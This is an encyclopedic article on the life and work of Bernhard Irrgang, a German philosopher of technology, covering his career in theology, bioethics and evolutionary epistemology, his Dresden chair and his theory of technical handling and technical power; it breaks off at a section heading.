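# Bernhard Irrgang: life and work of a German philosopher of technology

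## What did Bernhard Irrgang study, and what did he work on before Dresden?

Bernhard Irrgang was a German philosopher of technology. He was born in Würzburg on 22 August 1953 and died in Dresden on 7 February 2024, according to the library catalogue entry *Irrgang, Bernhard 1953-2024* (RelBib). He held the chair for philosophy of technology at the Technische Universität Dresden from 1993 to 2019 and published just under thirty books, according to his colleague Johannes Rohbeck's obituary, *Prof. em. Dr. Dr. Bernhard Irrgang gestorben* (2024).

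Philosophers of technology ask what technology is, how people make and use it, and how to judge it. They may ask whether an engineer's knowledge is just applied physics, or who is responsible when a dam breaks. Irrgang brought two older methods to such questions. Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, developed around texts such as scripture and statutes, where understanding each sentence depends on understanding the whole text, and vice versa. Irrgang applied it to technical practice too, because he thought we understand a machine from what people use it for and take it to be, and only partly from its construction. Phenomenology describes things as a person experiences them, before any theory explains them. A phenomenologist studying hammering would start with the carpenter's experience of feeling the nail through the hammer while hardly noticing the hammer itself, and leave the physics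 of the blow for later. For Irrgang, the person who has the experience always has a living body.

He came to all this by a roundabout way, through the history of scepticism, Catholic moral theology and the biology of behaviour.

### Two doctorates and a late habilitation

The main source for Irrgang's early career is the CV on the website of TU Dresden, his employer. Irrgang presumably supplied the information himself. The English version is badly translated, so the names of posts and organizations in it may be inaccurate.

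Irrgang studied philosophy, Catholic theology, German language and literature, and Indology (the study of the languages and cultures of India) at Würzburg. The CV lists him as an "assistant lecturer" there from 1973, the year he turned twenty, but the translator probably confused his student years with a later post. He took the first state examination for secondary-school teachers in 1979–80 and became a lecturer in the philosophy department in 1982/83.

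His doctoral thesis in philosophy was *Skepsis in der Aufklärung* ("Scepticism in the Enlightenment"). The CV places the degree between 1973 and 1982, and the thesis was published as a book in Frankfurt in 1982. It examined the role of sceptical arguments, and of attempts to refute them, in the eighteenth century. Irrgang drew on it a few years later in a theological article, *Zur Problemgeschichte des Topos »christliche Anthropozentrik« und seine Bedeutung für eine Umweltethik* (roughly, "On the history of the commonplace of 'Christian anthropocentrism' and its importance for an environmental ethics"). Descartes had tried to overturn every prejudice at once. As Irrgang read them, the philosophers of the eighteenth century went further and concluded that if all opinions must be justified by argument, so must philosophy, and the sceptic may question its standing too. His example is theodicy,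 the attempt to square God's goodness with the evils of the world, in which philosophers who used reason to judge God soon began to question whether reason was competent to do so. Irrgang approved of this self-questioning because it allowed the Enlightenment to correct its one-sidedness without giving up on reason. TU Dresden's page for his chair, *Willkommen an der Professur für Technikphilosophie*, still lists scepticism that turns back on itself among his research topics for 2014 to 2019.

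After his first doctorate, Irrgang continued his studies at Passau from the summer of 1983 and in Munich from the winter of 1984/85 to the summer of 1986. He also held a research post in the history of philosophy at Braunschweig in 1985. In 1991 he received a second doctorate, in Catholic theology, from Würzburg. His colleague Rohbeck connects this training with his later work, writing in an obituary that Irrgang was guided by the Christian view of the human being in his ethics of technology. Irrgang's own writings from before Dresden support this.

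Irrgang earned his last qualification, a habilitation in philosophy, at Bamberg in 1996, three years after he took up the Dresden professorship. German universities traditionally required a habilitation, a second and larger piece of academic work after the doctorate, before they would appoint a scholar to a chair. TU Dresden doesn't give the topic of Irrgang's habilitation or say why it came so late. The institute was only a year old when it hired him, which may be part of the reason.

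### Moral theology and the gene laboratory

From 1986 to 1991 Irrgang worked at the institute for moral theology of the University of Munich, where his CV lists him as "Chief Assistant". The contributor notes in an issue of *Stimmen der Zeit*, a Jesuit monthly he wrote for in those years, give his German title as *Akademischer Rat* (a salaried academic rank below professor) at the chair of moral theology. His article in that issue was about the greenhouse effect and proposed moral rules for the world's energy supply.

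Alongside this, he taught the philosophy of biotechnology and bioethics from 1988 to 1993 at the Gene Centre in Martinsried, a molecular biology centre near Munich. He also worked with H. Domdey of the Gene Centre on an EU-funded project on genetic counselling in four European countries. Genetic counsellors advise people, often prospective parents, on the risk of inherited disease and on what a test can and cannot tell them. The project's years are uncertain because its entry in his CV runs into another about adult-education classes. According to the CV, he also dealt with ethical questions on a European Commission body called "ESLA zu UGO", probably a working group on the ethical, social and legal aspects of human genome research. His last post before Dresden, in 1992/93, was as an assistant at Siegen in systematic theology, the branch concerned with Christian doctrine.

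For about five years, then, he worked for theologians and lectured among geneticists. During that time he and M. Lutz-Bachmann edited *Begründung von Ethik* ("The justification of ethics", 1990), a volume of seven papers from a conference of the Cusanuswerk, a Catholic scholarship foundation. The opening paper, by W. Zimmerli, is about genes. According to a notice of the book in *Buchbesprechungen*, Zimmerli defines ethics as the theoretical justification of moral norms, so ethicists who want to be taken for scientists must first justify their own competence. Irrgang had found eighteenth-century sceptics making much the same demand of philosophy. His later chapter on the ethics of genetics, in a 1996 handbook of applied ethics listed in the bibliography on Philosophie.ch's *Bernhard Irrgang*, belongs to the same line of work.

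### Is Christianity to blame for the ecological crisis?

In the 1980s a number of German writers blamed Judaism and Christianity for the exploitation of nature. The theologian Eugen Drewermann argued that the two religions had licensed it by placing human beings at the centre of creation, a view he called "anthropocentrism", and that only a new religious sense of unity with the world could help. Irrgang replied in an article on the history of anthropocentrism. He objects that these critics never show at what point the doctrine that God made man in his image (Genesis 1) became a justification for domination.

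Irrgang himself looks for the point where the crisis began. He reads Protagoras's saying that man is the measure of all things as a claim about how little a single person can know beyond his own senses, not as an early form of human arrogance. In the fifteenth century, Nicholas of Cusa called man a "second god", but he meant that man makes concepts and measures the world by knowing it, without changing it. Irrgang places the break about thirty years later, with Pico della Mirandola, for whom man can be whatever he wills to be. Irrgang calls what follows the "autonomy experiment" of the modern age. In his view, by the time Descartes promises to make us masters and owners of nature, human beings have already lost some of the freedom Pico gave them and do what the method requires. Irrgang sees the more likely cause of the crisis here, in "instrumental reason", the use of reason merely as a tool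 for calculating means.

He does not want to undo the experiment and thinks nobody could, because a person who renounces self-determination has still chosen what to be. But it has to include a recognition of limits, and for a Christian it carries duties, because love of one's neighbour extends to future generations and love of God to what God made.

This is only a partial answer to Drewermann. Irrgang shows that learned Christians could hold the doctrine of God's image without any programme of domination. But Drewermann's charge also covered landowners, missionaries and manufacturers, and a handful of philosophers cannot show how those groups understood the doctrine.

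Irrgang's *Christliche Umweltethik* ("Christian Environmental Ethics"), a 351-page introduction published in 1992, reconstructs the debate on ecological ethics, then discusses the biblical texts on creation and the history of anthropocentrism, and closes with practical applications. The reviewer for *Stimmen der Zeit* admired how thoroughly he dealt with all 240 authors in his bibliography. According to the reviewer, Irrgang argued not only that anthropocentrism is compatible with care for nature, but that environmental ethics cannot do without it. He held that proposals such as Klaus Michael Meyer-Abich's "legal community of nature", in which natural things would have legal standing alongside people, are inconsistent and would amount to the end of ethics. In his view, critics of anthropocentrism confuse it with egoism and overlook that ethics always refers to human beings.

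The reviewer agreed, in a journal that had published Irrgang himself, but the argument has a gap. Only human beings can have duties, so in one sense ethics is addressed to them alone. That doesn't determine whom or what they owe those duties to. We owe a great deal to infants, for example, who have no duties themselves. Meyer-Abich could accept that only people can keep a moral rule and still hold that a river or a species has a claim on them.

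Theologians took notice of the book. The year after it appeared, P. Erbrich (1993) reviewed it in *Theologie und Philosophie* and Joachim Wiebering (1993) in *Theologische Literaturzeitung*. In *Theologische Quartalschrift*, Dietmar Mieth (1993) reviewed it together with a rival book by Michael Schlitt.

### Evolutionary epistemology and the textbook of 1993

Irrgang's other large subject before Dresden was the claim that biology can explain human knowledge. He had long had contact with biologists. According to his CV, he took part in a graduate seminar on behavioural research at Würzburg from 1976 to 1979 and later worked with an institute at "Seeweisen", evidently Seewiesen in Bavaria, where the zoologist Konrad Lorenz had directed a Max Planck institute. The German form of the theory also began with Lorenz.

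Evolutionary epistemology is the view that natural selection shaped the human ways of knowing. We perceive and think with a brain, which evolved like any other organ. An animal whose senses misled it about the edge of a cliff tended to leave fewer offspring. Over many generations, selection favoured senses and habits of mind that fitted the surroundings, and we have inherited them. So we can expect the basic structures of our cognition to roughly match the world, at least for the sizes, distances and speeds that mattered to our ancestors. The best-known philosophical version is by Gerhard Vollmer, whose book *Evolutionäre Erkenntnistheorie* first appeared in 1975 and had reached its eighth edition by 2002. His position, called hypothetical realism, is that a world exists independently of us and that our knowledge of it consists of hypotheses.

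Lorenz had given the theory its philosophical significance in 1941, with an essay on Kant. Kant had argued that the mind brings certain forms to all experience, among them space, time and causality. He called them a priori, meaning that we do not learn them from experience, because we could have no experience without them. Lorenz proposed that these forms are inherited. Each individual has them before any experience, but the species acquired them as it evolved.

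Most philosophers objected that this explains how beliefs arise but does not show that they are valid. Selection favors whatever helps an animal survive, and false beliefs can help. A deer that takes every rustle for a wolf is nearly always wrong but may live longer for it. Using the theory of evolution to prove that human knowledge is reliable is also circular, because the theory is itself a piece of human knowledge. And Kant had claimed that the a priori forms hold necessarily for everything we can experience, whereas an inherited trait might have turned out otherwise. The evolutionists responded by rejecting the demand for an ultimate justification and treating reliability as a hypothesis to be tested along with the rest of science. That is a respectable position, but it sets Kant's question aside without answering it.

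Irrgang published on sociobiology in 1985 and on evolutionary epistemology in 1986, and his textbook on evolutionary epistemology followed in 1993. In the introduction to the revised edition, *Lehrbuch der Evolutionären Erkenntnistheorie* (2001), which aims to follow the first edition's approach more consistently, he takes a middle position in the debate. He finds the school of Lorenz, Riedl, Wuketits and Vollmer, which he dates from 1975 to about 1990 and locates in Vienna and Giessen, too narrow. In his view, its members took over from older philosophy the prejudice that knowing happens in the intellect, and merely wanted to give it a biological foundation. He also finds their notion of explanation vague, because they want to name causes but do not claim that evolution strictly determines how we think.

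He was almost as critical of the philosophers who attacked the biologists. He headed his chapter on their criticism with the question of whether they were firing cannon at sparrows. He argues that a critic cannot simply presuppose a concept of philosophy and judge the biologists by it, since the biologists have put that concept in doubt.

Günther Pöltner (1995) reviewed the first edition of Irrgang's textbook over three pages of *Theologische Literaturzeitung*. He had published his own critical book on evolutionary epistemology, *Evolutionäre Vernunft* (1993), in the same year as the textbook. A defender of the theory replied to him in *Wahrnehmen, Erkennen, Wissen* with a complaint very close to Irrgang's, that Pöltner argued from "the" philosophical theory of knowledge when there are several. In the same reply, the defender conceded that the early evolutionists had been careless with philosophical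 terms. Irrgang and Pöltner thus both criticized Vollmer's school, but they seem to have disagreed about what would make such a criticism succeed.

Irrgang proposed widening the theory beyond the Vienna and Giessen school to include evolutionary accounts of how science develops, sociobiology, and the genetics of behaviour going back to Francis Galton, the Victorian founder of eugenics. He notes that Galton was wrong about heredity and that people used his ideas in eugenics, but he holds that any evolutionary account of cognitive abilities requires that they be inherited. Here he conflates inherited differences between people with inherited traits that everyone shares. Behavioural geneticists measure how far genes account for differences, in intelligence for example. The forms that interested Lorenz are supposed to be common to everyone, so there are no differences for geneticists to explain.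 Studies of inherited intelligence therefore lend little support to an inherited a priori.

The more fruitful addition drew on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who had rejected the picture of knowledge as adaptation to a ready-made world and treated cognition as something an organism does. Irrgang argued that evolutionary epistemology could become a research programme with a future only within a theory of action. The revised edition's chapter on science therefore opens with pragmatism, which ties knowledge to practice, and with implicit knowledge, the know-how a person has in doing something but cannot fully put into rules. Both ideas became central to his later work on technology.

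## What did he do as professor of philosophy of technology at TU Dresden?

Irrgang became a professor at TU Dresden on 1 October 1993, according to his CV, TU Dresden's *Inhaber* ("Holder of the chair"). Dresden had been part of East Germany until 1990. The university already had faculties of natural science and engineering, but its faculty for the humanities and social sciences was new, and the university had founded its institute of philosophy only in 1992. Rohbeck counts Irrgang among the institute's first professors and credits him with helping to start cooperation between the new faculty and the old ones.

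Much of that work was teaching. Besides introductory lectures, seminars and research colloquia for philosophers, Irrgang regularly taught courses in the Studium Generale, which is open to students of every subject. He also taught future schoolteachers. Schools in Saxony offer ethics to pupils who do not take religious education, and applied ethics made up a large part of the training to teach it. Rohbeck says that this was a special didactic task for Irrgang, but does not describe how he approached it. Rohbeck also says that the introductory courses were well attended, but he gives no figures and was writing an obituary on behalf of the institute.

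### Research with foresters, architects and doctors

Irrgang's CV lists several joint projects with other faculties. From 1996 to 2005 he belonged to what was apparently a doctoral training group on local renewable energy, funded by the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main research funding body. From 2008 to 2010 he worked with the university's foresters on forest use in Ethiopia, Sudan and Kenya. From 2008 to 2011 he worked with the architects on a project about theme parks, part of which, in 2010, dealt with the pleasure people take in using technology. Between 2010 and 2015 he took part in projects on predictive medicine, which estimates a person's risk of a disease before any symptoms appear, and on "assisted living", homes with built-in electronics that help old or ill people manage on their own.

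In the forestry project, Irrgang worked on the "cultural embeddedness" of forest use. A forester can calculate how much timber a hillside will yield each year, but whether a plan based on that figure works also depends on who has always gathered firewood there, whom the villagers regard as the owner, and whether they see the forest as a stock of timber at all. An anthropologist could ask the same questions, probably with better training in fieldwork. Irrgang's claim to a place in such projects rested on his hermeneutics, in which he counted these matters as part of the technology itself. The CV gives only titles and dates for the projects, so it is hard to tell how much he influenced the foresters or architects.

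### Offices and advisory posts

Irrgang directed the university's Centre for Interdisciplinary Technology Research, but his CV and his obituary seem to differ on when. Rohbeck writes in the obituary that Irrgang led the centre "initially", which suggests the years after his arrival in 1993, while the CV lists "1999/2002". Rohbeck may have meant the centre's early years, or just the earlier part of a career that lasted a quarter of a century. The CV is more specific and probably more reliable. It also lists Irrgang as director of the institute of philosophy in "2001/2003", so he seems to have run both for a year or so.

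Rohbeck calls him a policy adviser to several institutions but doesn't name them. The CV lists them, and some of the posts continued his bioethics work from Munich. From 1996 he advised the Human Tissue and Cell Research foundation on ethics. The foundation supplies laboratories with human tissue left over from operations, which raises the question of what patients must agree to before researchers or companies may use their tissue. From 1999 to 2001 he sat on a working group on human genetics at the European Academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler. From 2007 to 2009 he was a Krupp fellow in Greifswald, working with a group on personalized medicine, the attempt to choose drugs and doses to suit a patient's genes.

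Irrgang also held two posts that brought him closer to engineers: he belonged to a committee on technology and interculturality of the VDI, the Association of German Engineers, from 2002 to 2005, and to a working group on innovation at acatech, the German academy of engineering, from 2004 to 2008. His link to acatech is also documented outside his own CV. A volume on the conditions and driving forces of innovation, which acatech put online in 2018, contains his chapter on cultures of innovation, technology transfer and technical modernization. Technology transfer means moving a technology from one place to another, often from a rich country to a poorer one. The VDI committee presumably dealt with it too.

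### The 2017 statement on gene-edited plants

One short piece of his public advice is available in full. Deutscher Ethikrat's *Brauchen wir eine neue Gentechnik-Definition?* (2017) ("Do we need a new definition of genetic engineering?") documents a discussion held in Berlin on 14 February 2017 by the DFG, the Leopoldina (Germany's national academy of sciences) and the German Ethics Council. CRISPR/Cas, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen spot, prompted the discussion. Breeders can use it to make small mutations that might also have arisen by chance or been produced by treating plants with chemicals or radiation. Plants bred with chemicals or radiation needed no special approval. It was unclear whether edited plants did, because the European definition of a genetically modified organism reflected the technology of 1990. The question was already before the European Court of Justice.

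Science Media Center Germany, a press service for science journalists, asked speakers and other experts what the arguments were for and against a new definition, and how it should be worded. It published nine answers in *Experten-Statements* (2017).

Irrgang's answer opens with the slogan that acting against nature is impossible, by which he presumably means that any device that works does so by nature's own laws. Greek philosophers, he writes, contrasted farming with the crafts, which they saw as unnatural and as outwitting nature. Galileo refuted this by treating mechanical devices as a means of investigating nature in experiments. The old division survived in another form, he says, because natural scientists judge a technology by causes and effects while social scientists and ethicists judge it by values, and few people try to do both. He thought that recent changes in biology made it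 easier to combine the two. Geneticists could now transfer genes precisely and remove the carriers that had brought them in, and "guided evolution" might help to design renewable raw materials. The old definition therefore obstructed research that humanity could not do without while climate change was speeding up evolution. He added that the economic misuse of genetic engineering, "as with Monsanto", deserved far more attention.

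Irrgang's historical argument does not show which plants a state should test before farmers sow them, because everything that works obeys the laws of nature, including nerve gas. The legal question was also narrower. Detlef Bartsch of the federal food safety office explained in the same collection that a plant legally counts as genetically modified only if the change in its genome could not have come about naturally. Irrgang's slogan does not answer Margret Engelhard of the nature conservation agency, who disagreed with Bartsch about edited plants. She argued that even a small change to the genome can greatly alter an organism's properties and so affect people and the environment.

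He also did not suggest a definition, though he was asked for one. The plant geneticist Detlef Weigel proposed one that would exempt edited plants containing no DNA from unrelated organisms. In his remark about Monsanto, Irrgang was the only one of the nine experts to name a company. But a definition of genetic modification determines which plants need approval and does little about patents or a seed company's power over farmers, so addressing his worry would require other laws.

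In July 2018 the Court of Justice decided that gene-edited plants fall under the rules for genetically modified organisms, the outcome Irrgang had argued against. He seems not to have commented regularly in the press. Science Media Center Germany's entry for him, *Prof. Dr. Dr. Bernhard Irrgang*, lists only this one statement.

### The robotics workshop of 2010 and the book series

Irrgang edited a book series with the publisher Peter Lang, titled *Dresden Philosophy of Technology Studies* in English and *Dresdner Studien zur Philosophie der Technologie* in German. It reached at least five volumes. The fourth was a 2011 collection of essays about Irrgang's philosophy by Arun Kumar Tripathi, a researcher in his department. The fifth came out of a workshop and is an example of the chair's work with people from other countries and disciplines.

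The workshop took place on 11 and 12 November 2010. Its programme, TU Dresden's *Future of Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2010), lists Irrgang as the contact and a room at Dresden's other technical institution, the Hochschule für Technik und Wirtschaft, as the venue. The organizers wanted to know how robots affect daily life, whether people can trust them, and whether Germans and Japanese understand them differently. The Fritz Thyssen Stiftung, a private German research foundation, paid part of the costs. The rest came from a Japanese research grant and a government-funded philosophy centre at the University of Tokyo.

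Nine people gave talks. Three came from Japanese universities. Kohji Ishihara of the University of Tokyo spoke on roboethics, the ethics of building and using robots, and Maika Nakao, a doctoral student there, spoke on robots in Japanese popular culture. Jorge Solis, a roboticist at Waseda University, discussed whether people would accept humanoid robots. Thomas Christaller of the Fraunhofer Society, a large German organization for applied research, surveyed robotics research in Germany. Michael Decker of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented a technology assessment of autonomous robots, a study of their likely consequences meant to inform decisions about them. Walther Zimmerli, a philosopher who was then president of the technical university in Cottbus, gave the opening talk. He is probably the W. Zimmerli whose paper on genes opened the volume on ethics that Irrgang co-edited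 in 1990. Mark Coeckelbergh came from Twente in the Netherlands, and Tripathi and Michael Funk came from Irrgang's department. Irrgang gave no talk but had the last hour and a half to review the workshop.

*Robotics in Germany and Japan* (Funk and Irrgang 2014) took a little over three years and contains contributions from seven of the nine speakers. Funk replaced his talk on trust in robots with a chapter on humanoid robots and human knowing, and Solis wrote his chapter with his colleague Atsuo Takanishi. The book has nothing by Tripathi or Christaller. Without Christaller, it has no survey of German robotics to set beside Ishihara's chapter on Japan, which weakens the comparison promised in its title. The editors added a chapter by Irrgang on robotics as a vision of the future, one by Funk and Jörg Jewanski on musical instruments and robots, and three essays, including Gerd Grübler's "Android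 Robots between Service and the Apocalypse of the Human Being".

In his introduction, Zimmerli defines robots as mechanical instruments that display intelligent behaviour. He finds the idea in Aristotle, who wrote that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would need no slaves. (The word "robot" is Czech, not Russian as Zimmerli says.) He then argues that if human beings are the creatures who realize their own nature by changing the nature around them, and if value comes only from what people do, a world in which robots did all the work would lack both human nature and value. He offers this as a thought experiment and does not expect such a world.

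The part about value follows from his definition. If only people can create value, robots create none, however well they feed and house everybody. The more interesting question is whether people in such a world would miss anything. Zimmerli points to the unemployed, most of whom, in his view, have a decent income from social security and suffer because they contribute nothing. Many unemployed people would dispute that their income is decent. Even if he is right that they suffer, part of the suffering may come from comparing themselves with neighbours who go to work. Nobody in a fully automated world would have such neighbours, so the experience of the unemployed is a doubtful guide to it.

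The publisher had the volume peer-reviewed, and it is free to read online. Libraries jointly paid for the open access through Knowledge Unlatched, a scheme for making academic books free to everyone.

### Colleagues, doctoral researchers and the end of the chair

Irrgang ran a colloquium in which doctoral researchers presented their work, but it is uncertain how many doctorates he supervised, or whose. The person he is most likely to have supervised is Paul Stadelhofer, who had helped to proofread the robotics volume, though Stadelhofer's staff page, TU Dresden's *Dr. Paul Raphael Stadelhofer*, does not name his supervisor. The page lists talks he gave in Irrgang's colloquium in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2017, on topics from problem-solving in technical development to the history of the sustainability debate. The last talk had the same title as the thesis with which he completed his doctorate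 in June 2018, *Die Akzeptabilität von Green Technology* ("The acceptability of green technology").

Other people worked at the chair but are not known to have taken doctorates under Irrgang. Tripathi was a research assistant from 2002 to 2009, and his publisher, Peter Lang, still described him in 2011 as a doctoral researcher in the department. According to the publisher Steiner, Gokul Somasekharan, who reviewed Tripathi's book in 2016, also translated Irrgang's *Handling technical Power* into English. Funk worked at TU Dresden from 2007 to 2015 and then moved to Austria, where, according to the University of Vienna's *Michael Funk*, he began a doctoral thesis on social robots and the study of early humans. Manja Unger-Büttner, who wrote one of the essays in the robotics volume, trained as a designer before studying philosophy. According to Fachhochschule Dresden's *Manja Unger-Büttner*,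 she specialized further in the philosophy of design while on Irrgang's staff. She now teaches design ethics at the Fachhochschule. She and Friederike Frenzel published an obituary of Irrgang in the review journal *Philosophischer Literaturanzeiger* in 2024.

Irrgang had a new team of researchers and doctoral students for his last years in the post. The chair's page at TU Dresden lists their work between 2014 and 2019 as including gene technology, artificial intelligence, robotics, cyberwar, the digital humanities and a comprehensive philosophy of biology. A small team could not have covered all of these in depth, and the list seems to describe Irrgang's interests more than a research plan.

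He retired on 1 April 2019 but contributed in 2021/22 to a doctoral colloquium on explainable and trustworthy AI at the technical university in Kaiserslautern, together with Unger-Büttner and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig. By then his chair no longer existed as a unit. Its entry in the university's research register, TU Dresden's *Chair of Philosophy of Technology*, gives 31 December 2019 as its last active day and names Irrgang as its former holder. Some of the work continued at the university, where Stadelhofer has been doing ethical research since 2020 for a centre that develops the "tactile internet", technology for sending touch and movement over a network.

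## What do his main books say about technology?

Irrgang wrote most of his books while he held the Dresden chair. Apart from those on robots and posthumanism, the main ones on technology, the body, medicine and the internet are:

- *Philosophie der Technik* (2001 onwards): a general philosophy of technology in several volumes. The third, *Technischer Fortschritt* (2002), is about the legitimacy of technical innovations.
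- *Gehirn und leiblicher Geist* ("Brain and embodied mind", 2007): a philosophy of mind.
- *Technik als Macht* ("Technology as power", 2007): essays on technology and politics.
- *Philosophie der Technik* (2008): a separate book under the old title, from a different publisher.
- *Der Leib des Menschen* ("The human lived body", 2009): an outline of what a human being is, starting from the body.
- *Grundriss der Technikphilosophie* (2009): a 230-page outline of the philosophy of technology.
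- *Homo Faber* (2010): work, the technical way of life and the lived body.
- *Von der technischen Konstruktion zum technologischen Design* ("From technical construction to technological design", 2010): essays on what engineers do.
- *Bioethik in der philosophischen Diskussion* (2010): a volume on bioethics, edited with Thomas Rentsch.
- *Internetethik* (2011): essays on how people communicate online.
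- *Projektmedizin* (by 2015): new kinds of medicine and the way they change people's values.
- *Handling technical Power* (2014): his philosophy of technology in English.

The books overlap a good deal. Irrgang cites five of them for a single point in his chapter for the robotics volume (Funk and Irrgang). The chapter's opening pages contain most of the theory in English, though the translation is rough and readers have to guess what some terms mean.

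### Technical handling

Irrgang's basic term is "technical handling", meaning skilled human action with tools and artefacts. "Handling" probably translates *Handeln*, the ordinary German word for acting. Irrgang starts from what people do with a machine rather than from how it works.

Irrgang (1996), in *Von der Technologiefolgenabschätzung zur Technologiegestaltung* ("From technology assessment to the shaping of technology"), had already argued for this order. Technology assessors try to forecast a technology's effects on society so that politicians can act in time. Irrgang thought they usually came too late, because they need a prototype, and by the time one exists, the money already spent has become a reason to continue. Some sociologists proposed studying how technologies arise instead, but he thought they also concentrated on the device.

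His alternative was to apply hermeneutics to the uses of a device. A hammer on the wall, he writes, has no purpose and is value-neutral. Once a carpenter uses it to build a roof, or a murderer to kill, it has a purpose and we can judge it. The interpreter needs to know how the device works, in what situations people might use it, and what might follow. Nobody can describe a whole situation, so he looks for a few key factors.

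A hammer suits Irrgang's argument because it has so many uses. A landmine on a wall is not in use either, but its construction leaves little doubt about its purpose. Irrgang can allow for this, since he holds that construction leaves open a range of uses, and a range can be narrow. But then we can judge much from the device alone, and his approach differs less than he suggests from the ones he criticized.

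Irrgang also distinguishes technique from technology, which English speakers often use interchangeably. He uses "technique" for technical skill, the artefacts it produces and their use. He uses "technology" for technical knowledge, the teaching of it, and the machines and structures that come from it. A carpenter who cuts a joint by eye is practising a technique, while a structural engineering course and a computer-controlled saw both belong to technology. Irrgang dates technology, as a science of procedures, to the late eighteenth century. It has not replaced technique, because somebody still has to fit the machine-cut beam into a wall that is not quite straight.

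### Making, using and throwing away

Irrgang describes technical life as a cycle in which people make tools and other works, use or consume them, and then dispose of or recycle them. Each stage has a human side and a natural side. A bricklayer builds a wall, and the mortar sets by a chemical reaction. The tenants keep the windows shut to save on heating, and damp settles on the cold plaster. Decades later a demolition crew takes the house down, and any asbestos in it gets into the air as dust. A chemist could explain the mortar, the damp and the dust without mentioning people, but we have to talk about what people were doing to explain why the house was there or why the windows were shut.

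In the English text, making is "technical handling" in the proper sense, and using is "technical determined handling", which seems to mean action that depends on technical products. People make things so that somebody can use them, and what users do with them affects what people make next. Irrgang regards this mutual relation as the real subject of the philosophy of technology.

Economists study demand and sociologists study consumption, but Irrgang wants philosophers to study habitual use as an ability that groups of people learn. He argues that shoppers rely on their experience with earlier products, and increasingly on what other users write on the internet, rather than calculating the best choice. He adds that test subjects rate functional products highest, but real customers buy the one with the attractive design. He also makes the sweeping claim that developers have never known what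 usability means, and supports it with a single book.

The first chapter of *Handling technical Power* covers construction, use, maintenance and, in much less detail, disposal. Maintenance is a sensible addition, since owners spend far more years repairing a house than builders spend putting it up.

### Aristotle on the building site

Irrgang takes three terms from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and applies them to technical work. Poiesis is the routine, repeated production of the same thing. Slaves did this work in antiquity, labourers did it later, and machines can do it too. Praxis is creative work fitted to a particular situation, such as planning and building a house. Theoria is reflection on technology, from the knowledge of the millwright and the architect to the engineering sciences and the ethics of technology.

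Sawing two hundred identical rafters would be poiesis. Deciding where the cellar can go after the builders hit an underground spring would be praxis, because no routine covers it. An engineer who calculates the load on the new foundation is doing theoria, and so is a councillor who asks whether anyone should build on that slope. A good bricklayer may do all three. Irrgang counts repair, maintenance and modernization as creative work. He thinks machines can take over poiesis, as they did with spinning and weaving, but that the work is then no longer technical practice.

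Irrgang wrongly attributes this division to Aristotle. In the passage Irrgang cites, Aristotle uses building as an example of making (poiesis). He distinguishes making from action by their ends, not by whether the work is repetitive. A builder works to produce a house, which is distinct from the activity of building, whereas a person who acts well aims at no further product. Theoria, for Aristotle, is the contemplation of things that cannot be otherwise, so it would exclude engineering.

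The contrast between routine and creative work may still be useful, but it has to be justified without Aristotle. It also raises a problem about responsibility. Irrgang says that creative technical work is subject to morality and that whoever creates a construction is responsible for its design, but he leaves it unclear what a worker who fits the same type of fuse to bombs all day is responsible for.

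### Know-how and power

The builders who hit the spring rely on implicit knowledge. A plasterer can tell from the drag of the trowel when a wall is ready for smoothing, but a beginner could not learn this from her description. Irrgang allows that animals have some know-how of this kind and mentions the gull and the clam, presumably because gulls drop shellfish on rocks to open them. He says the gull lacks systematic knowledge of the world. In his view, a person's know-how is connected with everything else she understands, including that her own life is finite, so it is always partly creative. He gives no evidence about gulls to support this contrast. He also thinks people can put some of their know-how into words. In 1996 he wrote that they can reflect on it within limits, and his whole method depends on this.

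Skills and artefacts together give people what Irrgang calls technical potential, the range of things they could do. Technical power requires both the skill of people who are used to working together and authority over artefacts. To house its people, for example, a town needs bricklayers, electricians and engineers as well as control of land, cranes and cement. Technical power declines if people neglect maintenance, such as by letting roofs leak or failing to train replacements for electricians who retire.

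This explains fairly well why technology transfer, which Irrgang discusses in part of a chapter of *Handling technical Power*, often disappoints. A donor can ship a water pump to a village within weeks and give the villagers authority over it, but the people who can repair it are still at the factory.

The definition is less helpful about power over other people. Authority over artefacts comes from property, law or force, which are already forms of power, so Irrgang presupposes part of what he might be expected to explain. A landlord's power over her tenants, for example, depends little on anyone's building skills. Yet he wanted the concept to explain a great deal. In a chapter heading in *Handling technical Power*, he calls technics the basis of social formation and of economic and political power, and Irrgang (2013), in *Technikphilosophie, technisch-ökonomische Entwicklungspfade, permanente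 Innovation und Technik als Macht*, presented the idea in a business handbook on managing innovation.

Irrgang writes that technical development organizes itself without a controlling centre, and that in the past humanity set out on its path without knowing where it would end, though large technical systems may need government regulation. This is hard to reconcile with his hope of shaping technology. In 1996 he relied on *Leitbilder*, shared pictures of a goal that get people from different professions to work together. The "car-friendly city" of post-war planners would be an example. But he also accepted, from the sociologists he was drawing on, that nobody can create a *Leitbild* on demand.

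### Heidegger and Habermas

Martin Heidegger, the most influential German philosopher to write about technology, held that modern technology makes everything appear as stock to be used, so that even a river becomes a supply of power. Irrgang grants that Heidegger discovered important features of both older techniques and modern technologies, but says Heidegger hid them "behind his word-magic". Irrgang thinks Heidegger shows why a philosophy of technology matters but does not supply one.

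Heidegger asked what modern technology is as a whole, and his answer covers both the hydroelectric plant on the Rhine and the hospital scanner. Irrgang wanted to judge particular uses of technology, some of which are better than others, and he rejected theories that find a purpose or value in the instrument itself. A follower of Heidegger could reply that judging uses one by one never gets to the attitude that made people see the river as a power supply in the first place. Irrgang's account of technology's consequences does include "paradigmatic" ones, which change people's picture of the world and with it the conditions for everything else. But he thought these were mainly of historical interest and said that uncertain risks matter most in practice. He therefore gave Heidegger's question a low priority and did not really answer it.

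Irrgang disagreed with the social philosopher Jürgen Habermas about work. Habermas had separated purposive action, which includes work and technology, from communication between people. Irrgang replied that people who use technology are usually doing both, and that it is a fallacy to treat instrumental action as suspect in itself and communication as good in itself. For instance, he attributed the problems of assembly lines to how the work is organized and not only to the machinery. This view is milder than the one in his earlier article on Christianity and the environment, where he traced the ecological crisis to instrumental reason.

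### Hermeneutic ethics

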